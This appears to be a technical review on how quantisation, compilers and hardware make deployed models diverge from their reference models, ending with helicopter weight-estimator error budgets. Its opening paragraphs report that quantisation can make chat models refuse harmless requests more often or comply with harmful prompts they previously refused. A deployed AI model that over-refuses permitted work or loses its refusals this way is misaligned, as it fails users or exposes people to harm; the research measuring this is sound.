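Quantisation can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B refused fewer safe requests than the original, while a 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B refused more harmless requests that resembled attempts to get round its rules. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested harmful medical requests and found that refusal rates depended more on the model than on the format. At 16 bits, the rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%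 across models, but 4-bit quantisation still cut the lowest rate to 7.3%.

A steady refusal rate can hide individual failures, just as steady accuracy can. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantised the memory where a language model stores intermediate results for the text so far, rather than its weights. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%. But the model complied with 20.2% of the prompts it had previously refused, and new refusals of other prompts offset most of that change.

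Quantising to 8 bits usually changes a model's predictions less than quantising to fewer bits, but it can still reduce accuracy. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on 307,900 decisions. Quantising them to 8 bits changed accuracy by at most 0.018 percentage points and altered about 1% of the top choices. In a smaller test of the 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the runtime altered as many choices as 8-bit quantisation did. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% on a test of film-review sentiment, although most of the models in the paper lost between 1% and 4%.

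### Simulated quantisation and the device

Researchers often simulate quantisation on a server by rounding each number to the nearest value the format can represent, while doing the arithmetic in floating point. This is a quick way to compare quantisation recipes, but it leaves out the device's own rounding and assumes that the device can run every layer in the chosen format.

Results in simulation can differ widely from results on the device. In Shin's work on DETR, SmoothQuant, a method that reduces outliers in the activations, recovered 59.9% of the lost detection score in simulation but only about 9% on the device. The device's compiler could run only some of the matrix multiplications in 8 bits, so SmoothQuant could not be applied to the layers that caused most of the remaining loss.

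Other comparisons found much smaller differences. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used one quantisation scheme for their simulations and AMD's for the board, and the overall overlap score differed by less than 0.08 points between the two. Ahmed and Abbas found that only 6 of 16,363 labels changed between their converted 8-bit model and the final ExecuTorch file, though they did not run that file on a physical phone.

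Simulated results can differ between devices. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, found that AI accelerators from several makers gave different results for multiplication and rounding. Its 8-bit convolutions also differed more between devices than its 16-bit ones.

File size and speed are an easy first check that a device uses the smaller format. In *Performance Analysis of Post-Training Quantization for CNN-based Conjunctival Pallor Anemia Detection* (2025), the 16-bit model took up 4.61 MB and ran in 37 milliseconds. The 8-bit version took up 9.24 MB and ran in 92 milliseconds, and the 4-bit version took up 17.75 MB. When the file grows as the number of bits falls, it suggests that the software has added quantisation data to the model without storing its weights compactly.

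### Choosing a format

| Choice | Cost | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training quantisation | Calibration data, but no retraining | Flips, rare classes and thresholds on the device, after any change to the recipe, calibration data or runtime |
| Training with quantisation | Labelled training data and more computing | Everything tested on the reference model, because the weights are new, then the device tests |
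| Mixed precision | A search for sensitive layers, a larger file and a chip that supports both formats | The device tests, whenever a layer changes format or moves to another processor |
| Staying at 16 bits | Twice the memory of 8 bits, and often slower | Flips and thresholds on the device, including near-ties |

Post-training quantisation is the usual starting point, but whether it speeds up the model depends on the chip. The same 8-bit ResNet-50 ran 1.8 times faster than the 32-bit version on Shin's Raspberry Pi 5, but 1.65 times slower on an older Arm chip. The older chip can do 8-bit arithmetic, but it lacks the dot-product instruction, which multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and sums the products in one step. On that chip, quantisation saves memory but slows the model down and changes its predictions.

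**Training with quantisation** simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Sander, Dasari and colleagues (2025), in *On Accelerating Edge AI*, reproduce 2021 figures for MobileNetV2, whose accuracy was 71.9% originally, 63.7% after post-training quantisation and 70.9% after training with quantisation. For the larger Inception v3, the two methods were only 0.3 points apart. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) notes that training with quantisation needs the full labelled training data, which a company that bought its model may not have. Even with the higher accuracy, the model still needs the safety tests, because the driving network that ran through a stop line in Irfan and colleagues' simulator had been trained this way.

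**Mixed precision** keeps the most sensitive layers at higher precision, but finding them is difficult. Shin ranked 21 layers by a common measure of quantisation error, but the ranking had almost no relation to the accuracy lost. Rane restored one type of operation at a time to full precision. In ResNet-50, the best choice corrected 61% of the flips, while recalibrating the model with different images corrected 41% without extra precision. Engineers should judge a mixed-precision build by its flips and its results on rare classes, not by the error in each layer.

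**Staying at 16 bits** changes far fewer predictions. In Rane's tests, TensorRT's 16-bit builds changed at most 0.33% of image labels and none of the sentiment model's. But some chips run much slower at 16 bits. The dedicated AI accelerator on Shin's Jetson board was nearly 14 times slower at 16 bits than at 8. If memory is the limit, a smaller model at 16 bits could also work, but *Nexus* cites a study in which large, heavily quantised language models consistently beat smaller high-precision ones, down to about 3.5 bits per weight. The smaller model would also be a new reference model and need its own safety tests.

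## Checking the compiler, runtime and processor

A correct model file can still give different outputs on two machines. The file specifies the operations but not exactly how to carry them out, so the compiler, runtime and processor determine how to group each sum, when to round and sometimes which algorithm to use. Most of the resulting differences are tiny and come from rounding, but a few come from real faults, and engineers need tests that distinguish the two.

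### Why one file gives different numbers

Processors with different vector register widths group the terms of long sums differently. Schlögl and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on nine generations of two-core server processors from Intel and AMD. The processors fell into five groups, each with its own output, and the groups matched the vector instructions the processors support.

The number of cores can affect a model's output because the software splits each layer between them, and a core with too little work cannot fill its widest registers. In Schlögl and colleagues' detailed results, Intel's Skylake processors gave four different outputs for ResNet-18, one each with two, four, eight and sixteen cores. A much smaller network gave the same output at every core count. A team that tests on a four-core board and ships an eight-core version may therefore change the model's arithmetic, even if the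 model file and chip family stay the same.

Many processors have a **fused multiply-add** instruction, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. Separate multiply and add instructions round twice. For example, suppose the imaginary computer that keeps one significant digit calculates 4 × 3 − 10. With separate instructions, it rounds 12 to 10, subtracts 10 and gets 0. With a fused instruction, it subtracts 10 from the exact product and gets 2. The fused answer is more accurate, but it differs from the test results if the development machine used separate instructions.

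GPU software contains several algorithms for convolution, and none is the fastest for every layer. TensorFlow, the framework in Schlögl's experiments, times each candidate once on random data just before the first prediction, then uses the fastest. Other activity on the machine can change which one is fastest. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 runs of the same model on the same image used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs. Some algorithms gave identical results, such as two forms of matrix multiplication that differ only in how they store the data, but switching to Winograd convolution changed the output.

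**Operator fusion and fast math.** Fusing neighbouring operations can also change where rounding happens. In their survey *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen and colleagues measured the effect on a workstation GPU, using five small artificial networks at 32-bit precision. Compiled and uncompiled outputs differed by at most 0.000055 in the convolutional network and by less than 0.000002 in the other four.

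Fast math goes further by letting the compiler reorder sums as if rounding did not exist. It often also lets the compiler assume that no value is infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the code a processor returns for undefined results such as 0/0, so the compiler may delete a safety check for NaN. DeltaNN's highest optimisation level allowed fast math and changed no labels, but a working classifier is unlikely to produce infinities or NaNs from ordinary photographs.

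### When another processor runs part of the model

Neural processors in phones and vehicles support a narrow set of operations, mainly 8-bit matrix multiplication, and the CPU runs the rest. Splitting the work this way can change the model's outputs and slow it down. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), moving large arrays between processors can add 4 to 15 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame.

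The amount of fallback depends heavily on the model. On Shin's Jetson board, the dedicated AI accelerator ran almost all of ResNet-50, with two fallbacks to the GPU. With the same settings, the object detector DETR ran 326 layers on the accelerator and 404 on the GPU. It took 399 milliseconds per image, 30 times as long as on the GPU alone.

Engineers can miss a fallback to another processor because many settings allow the use of a processor but don't require it. On Apple devices, the setting that allows the Neural Engine also allows the CPU. *How Weight Encoding Affects Language Model Placement and Performance* (2026) therefore compared each model's timings under that setting, with the CPU only, and with the CPU and GPU.

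Timing can also reveal which routines ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that converting ResNet50V2 to 8 bits made it run five times faster on a newer Raspberry Pi but no faster on an older one, whose processor lacks the dot-product instruction. This suggests that the two boards used different routines, though the researchers call the evidence indirect. They recommend logging the backend that the runtime reports after each run, since the list it gives at the start can be wrong.

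### Up to 26 outputs from 75 platforms

Schlögl and colleagues' study of ordinary rounding differences is still the most detailed. They tested 64 CPU platforms and 11 GPU platforms, mostly rented from Google's and Amazon's cloud services. For a single model and image, the CPUs gave up to 16 different outputs and the GPUs up to 10, for a total of 26.

No CPU output changed when the team repeated a run on the same platform, but 39 of 99 GPU outputs did. The 99 outputs came from 11 GPUs, each processing three images with each of three networks. A single GPU test may therefore record only one of several outputs that the same machine can produce.

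Schlögl and colleagues report that such deviations rarely change the label of a natural image, although they had earlier constructed artificial images whose labels depended on the processor. Their main experiment used only three images per network, which is far too few to estimate how often labels change.

The study's age and hardware also limit how far its results apply to a new product. It used TensorFlow 2.5.0, from 2021, and did not test phone chips or dedicated neural processors. The team kept the framework, libraries and drivers fixed, but all three may change in a product. The main cause of the GPU variation still exists, though. NVIDIA's TensorRT still chooses implementations by timing them, but it does so when it builds the model, not at each start.

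### Larger disagreements between accelerators

In *Mind the Gap*, Wen and colleagues (not the compiler survey team) compared newer hardware, namely data-centre accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and a Mac desktop. Of their 100,000 artificial models, 87,840 ran on all five machines, and agreement with NVIDIA ranged from 99.8% for AMD to 86% for the Mac.

These percentages depend on how the team built its models. Each model combined about 1,000 operations from about 4,000 real networks. Given random numbers, such a model can divide by zero or reach unstable values that a trained classifier would not reach on photographs. One faulty operation can also affect many models, each of which counts as a separate disagreement. Most of the faulty operations on Huawei's accelerator are training operations, which a deployed model would never run.

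Compilation caused more disagreements. On the Mac and the Huawei accelerator, about 1.1% of the models gave different results after compilation than in PyTorch's default mode, and the differences were often large. NVIDIA and AMD had the fewest such cases, and most of those involved infinite or undefined values.

*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) compared the CPU outputs of 19 networks, of the kinds that products use, with their outputs on a GPU and in PyTorch's compiled mode. Of 672 checks, 484 (72%) passed. At each of the absolute tolerances 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.0001, 120 of 168 checks passed, and at 0.001, 124 passed. These results contradict the paper's claim that most failures were due to the tightest tolerances.

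Loosening the limit a thousandfold made only four more checks pass, so small rounding differences cannot explain most of the failures. Some failures were probably crashes rather than deviations, since the published script counts a crash as a failure and the paper lists incomplete support for operations among the main causes. The 28% failure rate therefore doesn't show how often two working versions disagree.

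### Why the labels can still agree

These results look inconsistent with DeltaNN, where neither the GPU nor the optimisation level changed a label. But the studies measured different outcomes.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schlögl and colleagues | Every bit of the output | Up to 26 different outputs on 75 platforms |
| Wen and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*) | Outputs within a tolerance, for artificial models | 86–99.8% agreed with NVIDIA |
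| Li | Outputs within a tolerance, with crashes counted as failures | 484 of 672 checks passed |
| Shin | Labels from a 32-bit ResNet-50 | Identical on 1,000 images for five pairs of processors |
| Louloudakis (DeltaNN) | Labels from three classifiers | Identical on 5,500 images across the GPUs |

Adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last bit of an output. A single-precision output just above 1 has to shift by about 5,000 times the smallest step the format can represent to fail the tolerance in *Mind the Gap*. Changing a label usually takes an even larger shift, because the top two scores are far apart for most images. DeltaNN's output numbers could therefore have differed on every image without changing a label.

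The Raspberry Pi experiment shows this within one study, because using a different library of routines changed every output but no label. The outputs still agreed to about 15 of their 23 stored binary digits on average, or between four and five decimal digits. Shin describes the 32-bit results as "bit-identical", but the figures count matching labels, so the underlying scores may have differed. For each pair of processors, 1,000 matching labels give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the flip rate.

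A tiny deviation can still matter if the software after the model sorts or compares the outputs. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, sorts them by score and discards any that overlap a better one. In one of Li's examples, the numbers differed by less than 0.00001 between processors, but the boxes were sorted in a different order, so the detector kept different ones. Li attributes this to inconsistent handling of ties. Sorting tied boxes by their position restored agreement and took almost no extra time. This works for exact ties, but not if rounding reverses the order of two close scores on one of the processors.

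### Faults inserted on purpose

Rounding is harmless, but a mistake in compiled code may not be. To study the effects of such mistakes, Louloudakis built MutateNN, which makes a small change to a model's graph or to the GPU code that the TVM compiler generates for it. He applied 21 kinds of change to seven image classifiers and ran the results on the four GPUs from the DeltaNN experiment. Before the changes, each classifier gave the same labels on all four GPUs.

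Some changes ruined the models on every device, so even a simple test would catch them. For example, switching from 32-bit numbers to smaller number types left the classifiers using fewer than 2% of the available labels. Changing stored values by about one part in 100 million had no effect on the labels.

The more worrying changes had different effects on different devices. In one, Louloudakis replaced "less than" with "less than or equal to" in conditions in the GPU code. InceptionV2 then gave different labels for up to 90.3% of the images on a server and on a phone-class board. With the same change, AlexNet's labels matched the original's for nearly every image on one server, but for only 77.5% of images on the phone-class board.

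These conditions control which threads do work. A GPU usually starts threads in fixed-size groups, so a layer may get more threads than it has outputs, and a condition keeps the extra ones idle. With the altered condition, an extra thread may read or write past the end of an array, where the data differs between devices. This explanation is plausible, but Louloudakis did not trace the cause. The experiment shows that a faulty build can pass on a development GPU and fail on the target device. It does not measure how often compilers make such mistakes, because he inserted the faults himself.

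### Evidence from phones and embedded chips

Several small tests on product hardware found close or exact agreement. Cidon and colleagues saw no instability across five phones when the image files decoded to the same pixels. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra got bit-exact results from their small 32-bit classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards spanning three processor designs, as long as the runtime used its ordinary CPU routines. In *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026), a custom circuit on a reprogrammable chip reproduced the scores and decisions of its software model on all 639 test images.

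There is less evidence for neural processors. A developer's notes for the language model *Gemma-4-E2B-it* report bit-exact agreement between two generations of Qualcomm's Hexagon processor, but only for 12 prompts and only for the stage that processes the prompt. In the Apple study, every model's raw scores had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 with the reference. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions, but even at 0.9999 the top prediction can change if two scores are nearly tied. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) found that almost all versions of ResNet-18 were close to 69% accurate on a phone's CPU, GPU and neural processor, but this doesn't show whether the individual labels matched.

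*MLVC* reports more variation in a test that sent random inputs through a very simple convolutional model on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm hardware. The outputs differed for most combinations of device, runtime and precision. The researchers had expected 8-bit arithmetic to remove differences between devices, but agreement was best for 32-bit numbers on CPUs. In that setting, ONNX Runtime gave closely matching outputs on different platforms, while Apple's Core ML and Intel's OpenVINO deviated slightly.

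*Intelligence per Iteration* (2026) tested puzzle-solving networks that repeat one computation many times and found that some of the phone builds failed without an error message. These builds solved no puzzles but still filled in 32–90% of the individual cells correctly, so a tester could mistake a faulty build for a working model given hard puzzles.

The researchers then simulated 46 faulty builds on an ordinary computer. The quantised model worked correctly in 30 of the simulations and fell only a few puzzles short in five more, so the device's own software tools had introduced the error in these cases. The other 11 failed in simulation too, but one of those models ran correctly on nearly every other device. Developers therefore cannot replace a test on the target device with a simulation or a test on a second device.

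### Documented faults

The table lists faults in compilers, runtimes or operator libraries. The first comes from *Intelligence per Iteration*, the second from Shin and the rest from *Mind the Gap*.

| Hardware | Fault | Where the hardware is used |
|---|---|---|
| Ethos-U, Arm's neural processor for small devices | All 14 quantised builds gave one constant output for every input | Embedded devices |
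| Qualcomm Hexagon | Ignored the scale factors in an 8-bit file; accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% | Phones and vehicles |
| Apple M4 Pro | Adding very large padding to an array corrupted its existing values | Desktop computers |
| Apple M4 Pro | Reshaping an array turned NaN into zero | Desktop computers |
| AMD MI300X | Batch normalisation appeared to replace NaN with values based on nearby data | Data centres |
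| Huawei Ascend 910B | A pooling operation returned numbers in the wrong format | Data centres |

Researchers found all of these in tests, not by investigating failures of products in use. The data-centre cases show what kinds of fault occur, but they involve accelerators that a phone or car would not contain.

Faults that hide NaN deserve particular attention. A NaN usually means that a calculation has broken down, so many programs check for it. If the device turns NaN into zero, the check misses the failure and the product receives an ordinary-looking number. AMD's accelerator hid a different kind of error, attempts to read outside an array. The NVIDIA machine stopped about 1,700 more models for this reason, but many of them ran on AMD without an error and produced outputs that could look correct.

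A compiler that stops with an error is safer than one that produces a model with plausible but wrong outputs. When Shin gave DEEPX's compiler a similar 8-bit file, it stopped with an error and produced no model. On the Qualcomm chip, quantising the model with Qualcomm's own tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. Teams should therefore check whether a chip accepts their quantised file before comparing its outputs.

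### The check, step by step

1. **Fix and record the versions.** Include the compiler, runtime, drivers, operating system and any libraries that process the model's output. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) shows why the last item matters. Sixteen sets of outputs from a Jetson board were identical in every byte. But when the researchers converted one saved array to physical units with the workstation's software and then with the board's, the results differed by up to 0.0039, although neither machine had rerun the model.
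2. **Find out what ran where.** Log the processor and backend for each part of the graph, and compare the timing with a CPU-only run.
3. **Repeat the run from a fresh start.** Repeating a prediction within one session can miss variation from timing trials, because the software may keep its first choice. Save a hash of the raw outputs each time. If an alternative output appears in 10% of starts, 30 restarts have about a 96% chance of revealing it. If the runtime makes its choices at build time, rebuild the model several times too.
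4. **Vary the threads and the load.** Run the model with each thread count that the product may use, and start it while other programs are busy. This tests the conditions that changed the outputs in Schlögl's experiments.
5. **Test every device variant.** Two phones with the same name may contain different chips, and a later production run may use a new one. Services such as Firebase Test Lab, which Cidon and colleagues used, let developers run an app on many phone models.
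6. **Compare with the reference model.** Measure the raw scores, the labels and the final decision after any sorting or thresholds, on a random sample and on near-ties. If one device deviates far more than the others, trace the difference layer by layer.
7. **Test the error handling.** Give the model an input that produces NaN in the reference model, and confirm that the product detects it. Do this on the final build, since fast math can remove the check.

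If two variants give bit-exact outputs on a large and varied test set, a team can reasonably run its longest tests on only one of them. The team has to make this comparison with the product's own model. In Schlögl's tests, the 64 CPU platforms gave three different outputs for a small network but 16 for a larger one. A match also holds only for the tested inputs and versions, so the team has to repeat the comparison after a driver update.

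### Deterministic settings and their cost

Frameworks have settings that make repeated runs give the same output. In TensorFlow, the setting uses the first available convolution algorithm instead of running timing trials to find the fastest. Two GPUs may support different algorithms, however, so their outputs may still differ. Li's script turned on similar settings in PyTorch, and more than a quarter of the checks still failed.

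Changing the number format helps only partly. When Schlögl and colleagues ran ResNet-18 on a selection of CPUs, they got nine different outputs with 32-bit numbers, four with 64-bit numbers and three with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit integers can remove the differences but isn't guaranteed to. The small 8-bit classifier on the Raspberry Pi boards gave bit-exact results even when the team switched the library of routines, but Shin's 8-bit ResNet-50 changed labels between processors with different routines.

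Schlögl and colleagues expect full determinism to slow a model down almost unavoidably, but they did not measure the slowdown. The compiler survey gives figures for a related choice, switching off compilation. A network made of simple element-by-element operations ran 8.2 times faster when compiled, and the convolutional network ran 1.12 times faster. An attention network, the kind at the core of language models, ran no faster. Giving up an optimisation can therefore slow a model greatly or not at all, and a team has to measure the effect on its own model.

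Recording the choices, as TensorRT's cache does, is often more practical than avoiding the trials because it keeps most of the speed and lets the team ship the same build it tested.

Deterministic settings are most useful during testing. If repeated runs always match, engineers can detect any change in the output by comparing hashes, and a change means that the input, software or hardware is different. The settings do not bring the deployed model's predictions any closer to the reference model's, because a faulty build can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

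Whether to keep these settings on in the product depends on how much time the model has for each frame. At 30 frames per second, a model that takes 20 milliseconds could become about 65% slower and still finish before the next frame, if nothing else needed the processor. If the slower version missed frames, a car might brake later, and that delay could be more dangerous than the rounding differences the settings remove.

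## Setting an acceptance limit: two helicopter examples

After measuring how far a deployed model deviates from its reference model, engineers have to decide how much deviation to accept. They can't rely on a tolerance from a software library's test suite, because the people who chose it did not know what the product has to do. Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have published two ways of setting the limit for small models meant to run on helicopters. In 2025 they calculated an error budget from each of a model's requirements, and in 2026 they required bit-exact output.

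Both papers use a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. Helicopters have no sensor for this, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, and use a deliberately pessimistic total. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and help maintenance teams predict how long parts will last.

### Two stages with a model description between them

Aviation engineers often draw a development project as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and tests against those requirements up the right. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, shows a version for machine learning with two Vs side by side, forming a W. Developers gather data, then train and test the reference model in the first V, and build and test the deployed model in the second.

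Evidence gathered on the trained model has to still hold for the implemented model after the handover in the middle of the W-shaped development process. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks developers to state the tolerances they expect when comparing the two models' outputs. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate those tolerances.

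Valot and colleagues' method starts with a model description, a file that lists the model's operations and weights but leaves out anything needed only for training, such as the learning rate. Engineers build the deployed model from this file. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) had already argued for such a description, because ordinary runtimes provide little information about how they compute and may modify the model. They consider this acceptable in most products but not in highly safety-critical ones. They built on a format called NNEF because its rules are public and almost fully defined, whereas Valot and colleagues chose ONNX because more tools support it.

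A description can leave many details of the arithmetic open. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical functions, in exact arithmetic | Number format, order of operations, rounding |
| 1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | Order of operations, approximations of functions such as e^x |
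| 2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations | Fused instructions, extra digits held inside the processor |
| 3 | The instructions, registers and rounding rule on the actual hardware | Nothing, so the outputs are bit-exact |

At level 1, for example, the description has to define the result of 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers, whose maximum is 127. At level 3, even the place where the processor keeps an intermediate result matters. Some registers hold more digits than memory does, so a number gets rounded if the compiler runs out of registers and moves it to memory.

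An ONNX file reaches roughly level 0. It names the number formats but doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range. The planned safety profile is meant to close this gap, among others. The code generator, the compiler and the processor determine everything else.

### From a requirement to an error budget

A team could carry the evidence over to the product by repeating every test on the product's hardware. It could also reverse-engineer the training framework and reproduce its arithmetic exactly, but this is expensive and works for only one version of the framework. Valot and colleagues instead propose dividing the work between two teams. The design team compares the reference model with the true values and makes sure it beats every requirement by a margin. The implementation team then checks that the deployed model's outputs stay within a distance e of the reference model's.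 If e is small enough compared with the margin, the deployed model still meets every requirement.

The simplest requirement limits the **largest error**. On any sample, the deployed model's error equals the reference model's error plus the deviation between the two models. The deviation is at most e in either direction, so

largest error (deployed) ≤ largest error (reference) + e.

If the largest error allowed is R, the deployed model meets the requirement whenever e is at most R minus the reference model's largest error. For the weight estimator, R is 1.0 and the reference model's largest error is 0.55, so e can be up to 0.45. Valot and colleagues give 0.44, probably because they started from unrounded figures.

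**Bias** is the average error with its sign, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The deployed model's bias equals the reference model's bias plus the average deviation. Since the average deviation also lies between −e and e,

|bias (deployed)| ≤ |bias (reference)| + e.

The requirement allows a bias of up to 0.03 in either direction, and the reference model's bias is −0.017. That leaves a limit of 0.013, which the paper gives as 0.012. One formula in the paper's text subtracts the largest error instead of the bias, which would make the limit negative, but the table uses the correct formula.

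The table shows the limits for six of the eight measures. The other two, both based on the variance of the errors, have looser limits than R². R² compares the model's squared errors with the spread of the true values. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average.

| Measure | Reference model | Requirement | Published limit on e |
|---|---|---|---|
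| Largest error | 0.55 | At most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | At most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | At most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.079 | At most 0.09 | 0.009 |
| R² | 0.841 | At least 0.83 | 0.008 |
| Bias | −0.017 | Between −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.012 |

The deployed model has to meet every requirement, so the smallest limit applies, which is the R² limit of 0.008. The percentage-error limit of 0.009 is not directly comparable because it is a fraction of each output. For an output of 0.5, it allows a deviation of 0.0045, which is less than 0.008.

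If the reference model only just meets a requirement, its margin is zero and only a bit-exact copy can pass. A developer can therefore make the implementation easier by training a model that exceeds the requirements.

The error budget is also only as strict as the requirements it is based on. The 2026 paper scales weight so that 0 is the helicopter's empty weight and 1 is its maximum take-off weight. If the 2025 figures use the same scale, and the two weights are 3,000 kg apart, the limit of 0.008 is 24 kg and the average error is about 160 kg. The requirement on the largest error would then allow an error of 3,000 kg, so any estimate between the two weights would pass.

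### Which number formats passed

Valot and colleagues ran the weight estimator on 4,288 samples and recorded its largest deviation from the reference model, which uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). They did the same on 2,000 samples with a three-layer network that estimates mechanical loads on a helicopter. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit floating-point formats with 11 and 8 bits of precision, and the INT formats are integers of 10 to 16 bits.

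Only the FP32 version ran on an embedded processor, an NXP T1042, as C code compiled without optimisation. The other formats ran on an Intel server in a modified ONNX Runtime, so their results don't include any further deviation on the helicopter's own hardware.

| Format | Weight estimator: largest deviation | Published result (limit 0.008) | Load model: largest deviation | Published result (limit 0.015) |
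|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Pass | 0.0000007 | Pass |
| FP32, server | 0.0000007 | Pass | 0.0000003 | Pass |
| INT16 | 0.0004 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| INT14 | 0.002 | Pass | 0.01 | Fail |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| BF16 | 0.02 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail |
| INT12 | 0.02 | Fail | 0.03 | Fail |
| INT10 | 0.03 | Fail | 0.1 | Fail |

On the embedded processor, the FP32 weight estimator deviated by at most 7 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2 grams on the 3,000 kg scale. This is less than one ten-thousandth of the limit. A 64-bit version on the server still deviated by 6 × 10⁻⁷. The extra precision hardly helps because the reference model itself contains 32-bit rounding errors.

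Two results for the load model look wrong. The paper marks INT14 and BF16 as failures, although both deviated by 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.015. Rounding cannot explain this, since any number that rounds to 0.01 is below 0.015. The failures would make sense if the team had truncated the deviations instead of rounding them, because the true values could then be as high as 0.0199. They would also make sense if the correct limit were lower than 0.015, and the appendix gives a reason to think it is.

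### A mistake in the budget for squared errors

The appendix derives the limits for mean squared error and R² in the same way as the others, but one step is wrong. Let dᵢ be the reference model's error on sample i and uᵢ the deployed model's deviation from the reference model, with |uᵢ| ≤ e. The deployed model's squared error is

(dᵢ + uᵢ)² = dᵢ² + 2dᵢuᵢ + uᵢ².

Averaged over all samples, the first term is the reference model's mean squared error and the last is at most e². The appendix takes the average of dᵢuᵢ to be at most e × |bias|. That is true if every deviation has the same size and direction, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel as they do in the bias. But a deviation can also push each prediction further from the truth, up where the model is too high and down where it is too low. Then dᵢuᵢ equals e × |dᵢ| on every sample, nothing cancels, and the average is e × MAE,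 where MAE is the mean absolute error. The correct bound is therefore

MSE (deployed) ≤ MSE (reference) + e² + 2e × MAE,

where MSE is the mean squared error.

Two samples are enough to show the problem. Suppose the reference model's prediction is 0.1 too high on one and 0.1 too low on the other, so its bias is 0, its MAE is 0.1 and its MSE is 0.01. If the deployed model's predictions are both 0.01 further from the truth, its errors are 0.11 and −0.11 and its MSE is 0.0121. The appendix's formula allows for a rise to only 0.0101, while the corrected formula gives 0.0121.

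The correction changes the weight estimator's most important limit. R² equals 1 − MSE/V, where V is the variance of the true values. An MSE of 0.005 and an R² of 0.841 therefore give a V of about 0.005/(1 − 0.841), or 0.031. R² can fall by 0.011 before it reaches the required 0.83, so the MSE can rise by 0.011 × 0.031, or about 0.00035.

- With the bias of 0.017, e² + 2e × 0.017 = 0.00035 gives e ≈ 0.008, the published limit.
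- With the MAE of 0.053, e² + 2e × 0.053 = 0.00035 gives e ≈ 0.003.

The FP16 version is now borderline. Its deviation is 0.003, known to only one digit, and the corrected limit could be anywhere between about 0.0027 and 0.0037 because the published figures are rounded. The other results for the weight estimator stay the same, and the FP32 deviation is still more than 4,000 times smaller than the limit.

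The load model has almost no bias (−0.0003) but an MAE of 0.033, so the mistake affects it more. The same calculation lowers its limit from 0.015 to about 0.003. FP16 and INT16 still pass with deviations of 0.002, and INT14 and BF16 fail with 0.01, as in the paper's table. The correction removes the inconsistency but doesn't show how the published results came about.

The FP16 weight estimator probably still meets its R² requirement despite the borderline result, because it would fail only if nearly every deviation were close to the maximum and in the worst direction. But the method is supposed to guarantee that the requirement is met, and for FP16 it no longer clearly does. A team that has the true values can check by calculating R² from the deployed model's outputs.

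The appendix uses the same faulty step for the two variance-based measures. For one of them, it also assumes that the average deviation approaches zero as the number of samples grows. A converted model can deviate in the same direction on most inputs, so engineers should measure the average deviation before relying on this assumption.

### Demanding bit-exact output

In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) took a redesigned weight estimator through the second V. The model reads 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each taken 25 times over 12 seconds of take-off. Its average error must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and its R² must stay above 80%. On 2,110 test samples, the reference model had an average error of 1.9% and an R² of 84.9%. The team counts these results as evidence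 for the deployed model too, provided both models give identical outputs.

Some of the design choices make identical outputs easier to achieve. The model is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a series step by step and carries information forward. LSTMs normally use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), but software libraries approximate e^−x differently. The team replaced the sigmoid with a clamp, which returns 0 for anything below 0, 1 for anything above 1, and x itself in between. They did this for speed and to keep values within a known range, but a clamp also needs no rounding. Replacing the sigmoid changes the model, which may then need further training to meet its accuracy requirement.

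The team also stored the trained weights in the helicopter's software as exact binary values, separate from the program code. At start-up, the computer verifies a checksum to confirm the weights are intact.

The team then compared nine builds with the reference model, covering two processors, three compilers and two number formats.

| Processor | Compiler | Format | Bit-exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
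| NXP T1042 | CompCert, optimised for size | INT16 | Yes |
| NXP T1042 | CompCert, optimised for speed | INT16 | Yes |
| NXP T1042 | CompCert, optimised for size | FP32 | Yes |
| NXP T1042 | CompCert, optimised for speed | FP32 | Yes |
| NXP T1042 | Diab | INT16 | Yes |
| NXP T1042 | Diab | FP32 | No |
| NXP T1042 | Diab, strict floating-point option | FP32 | Yes |
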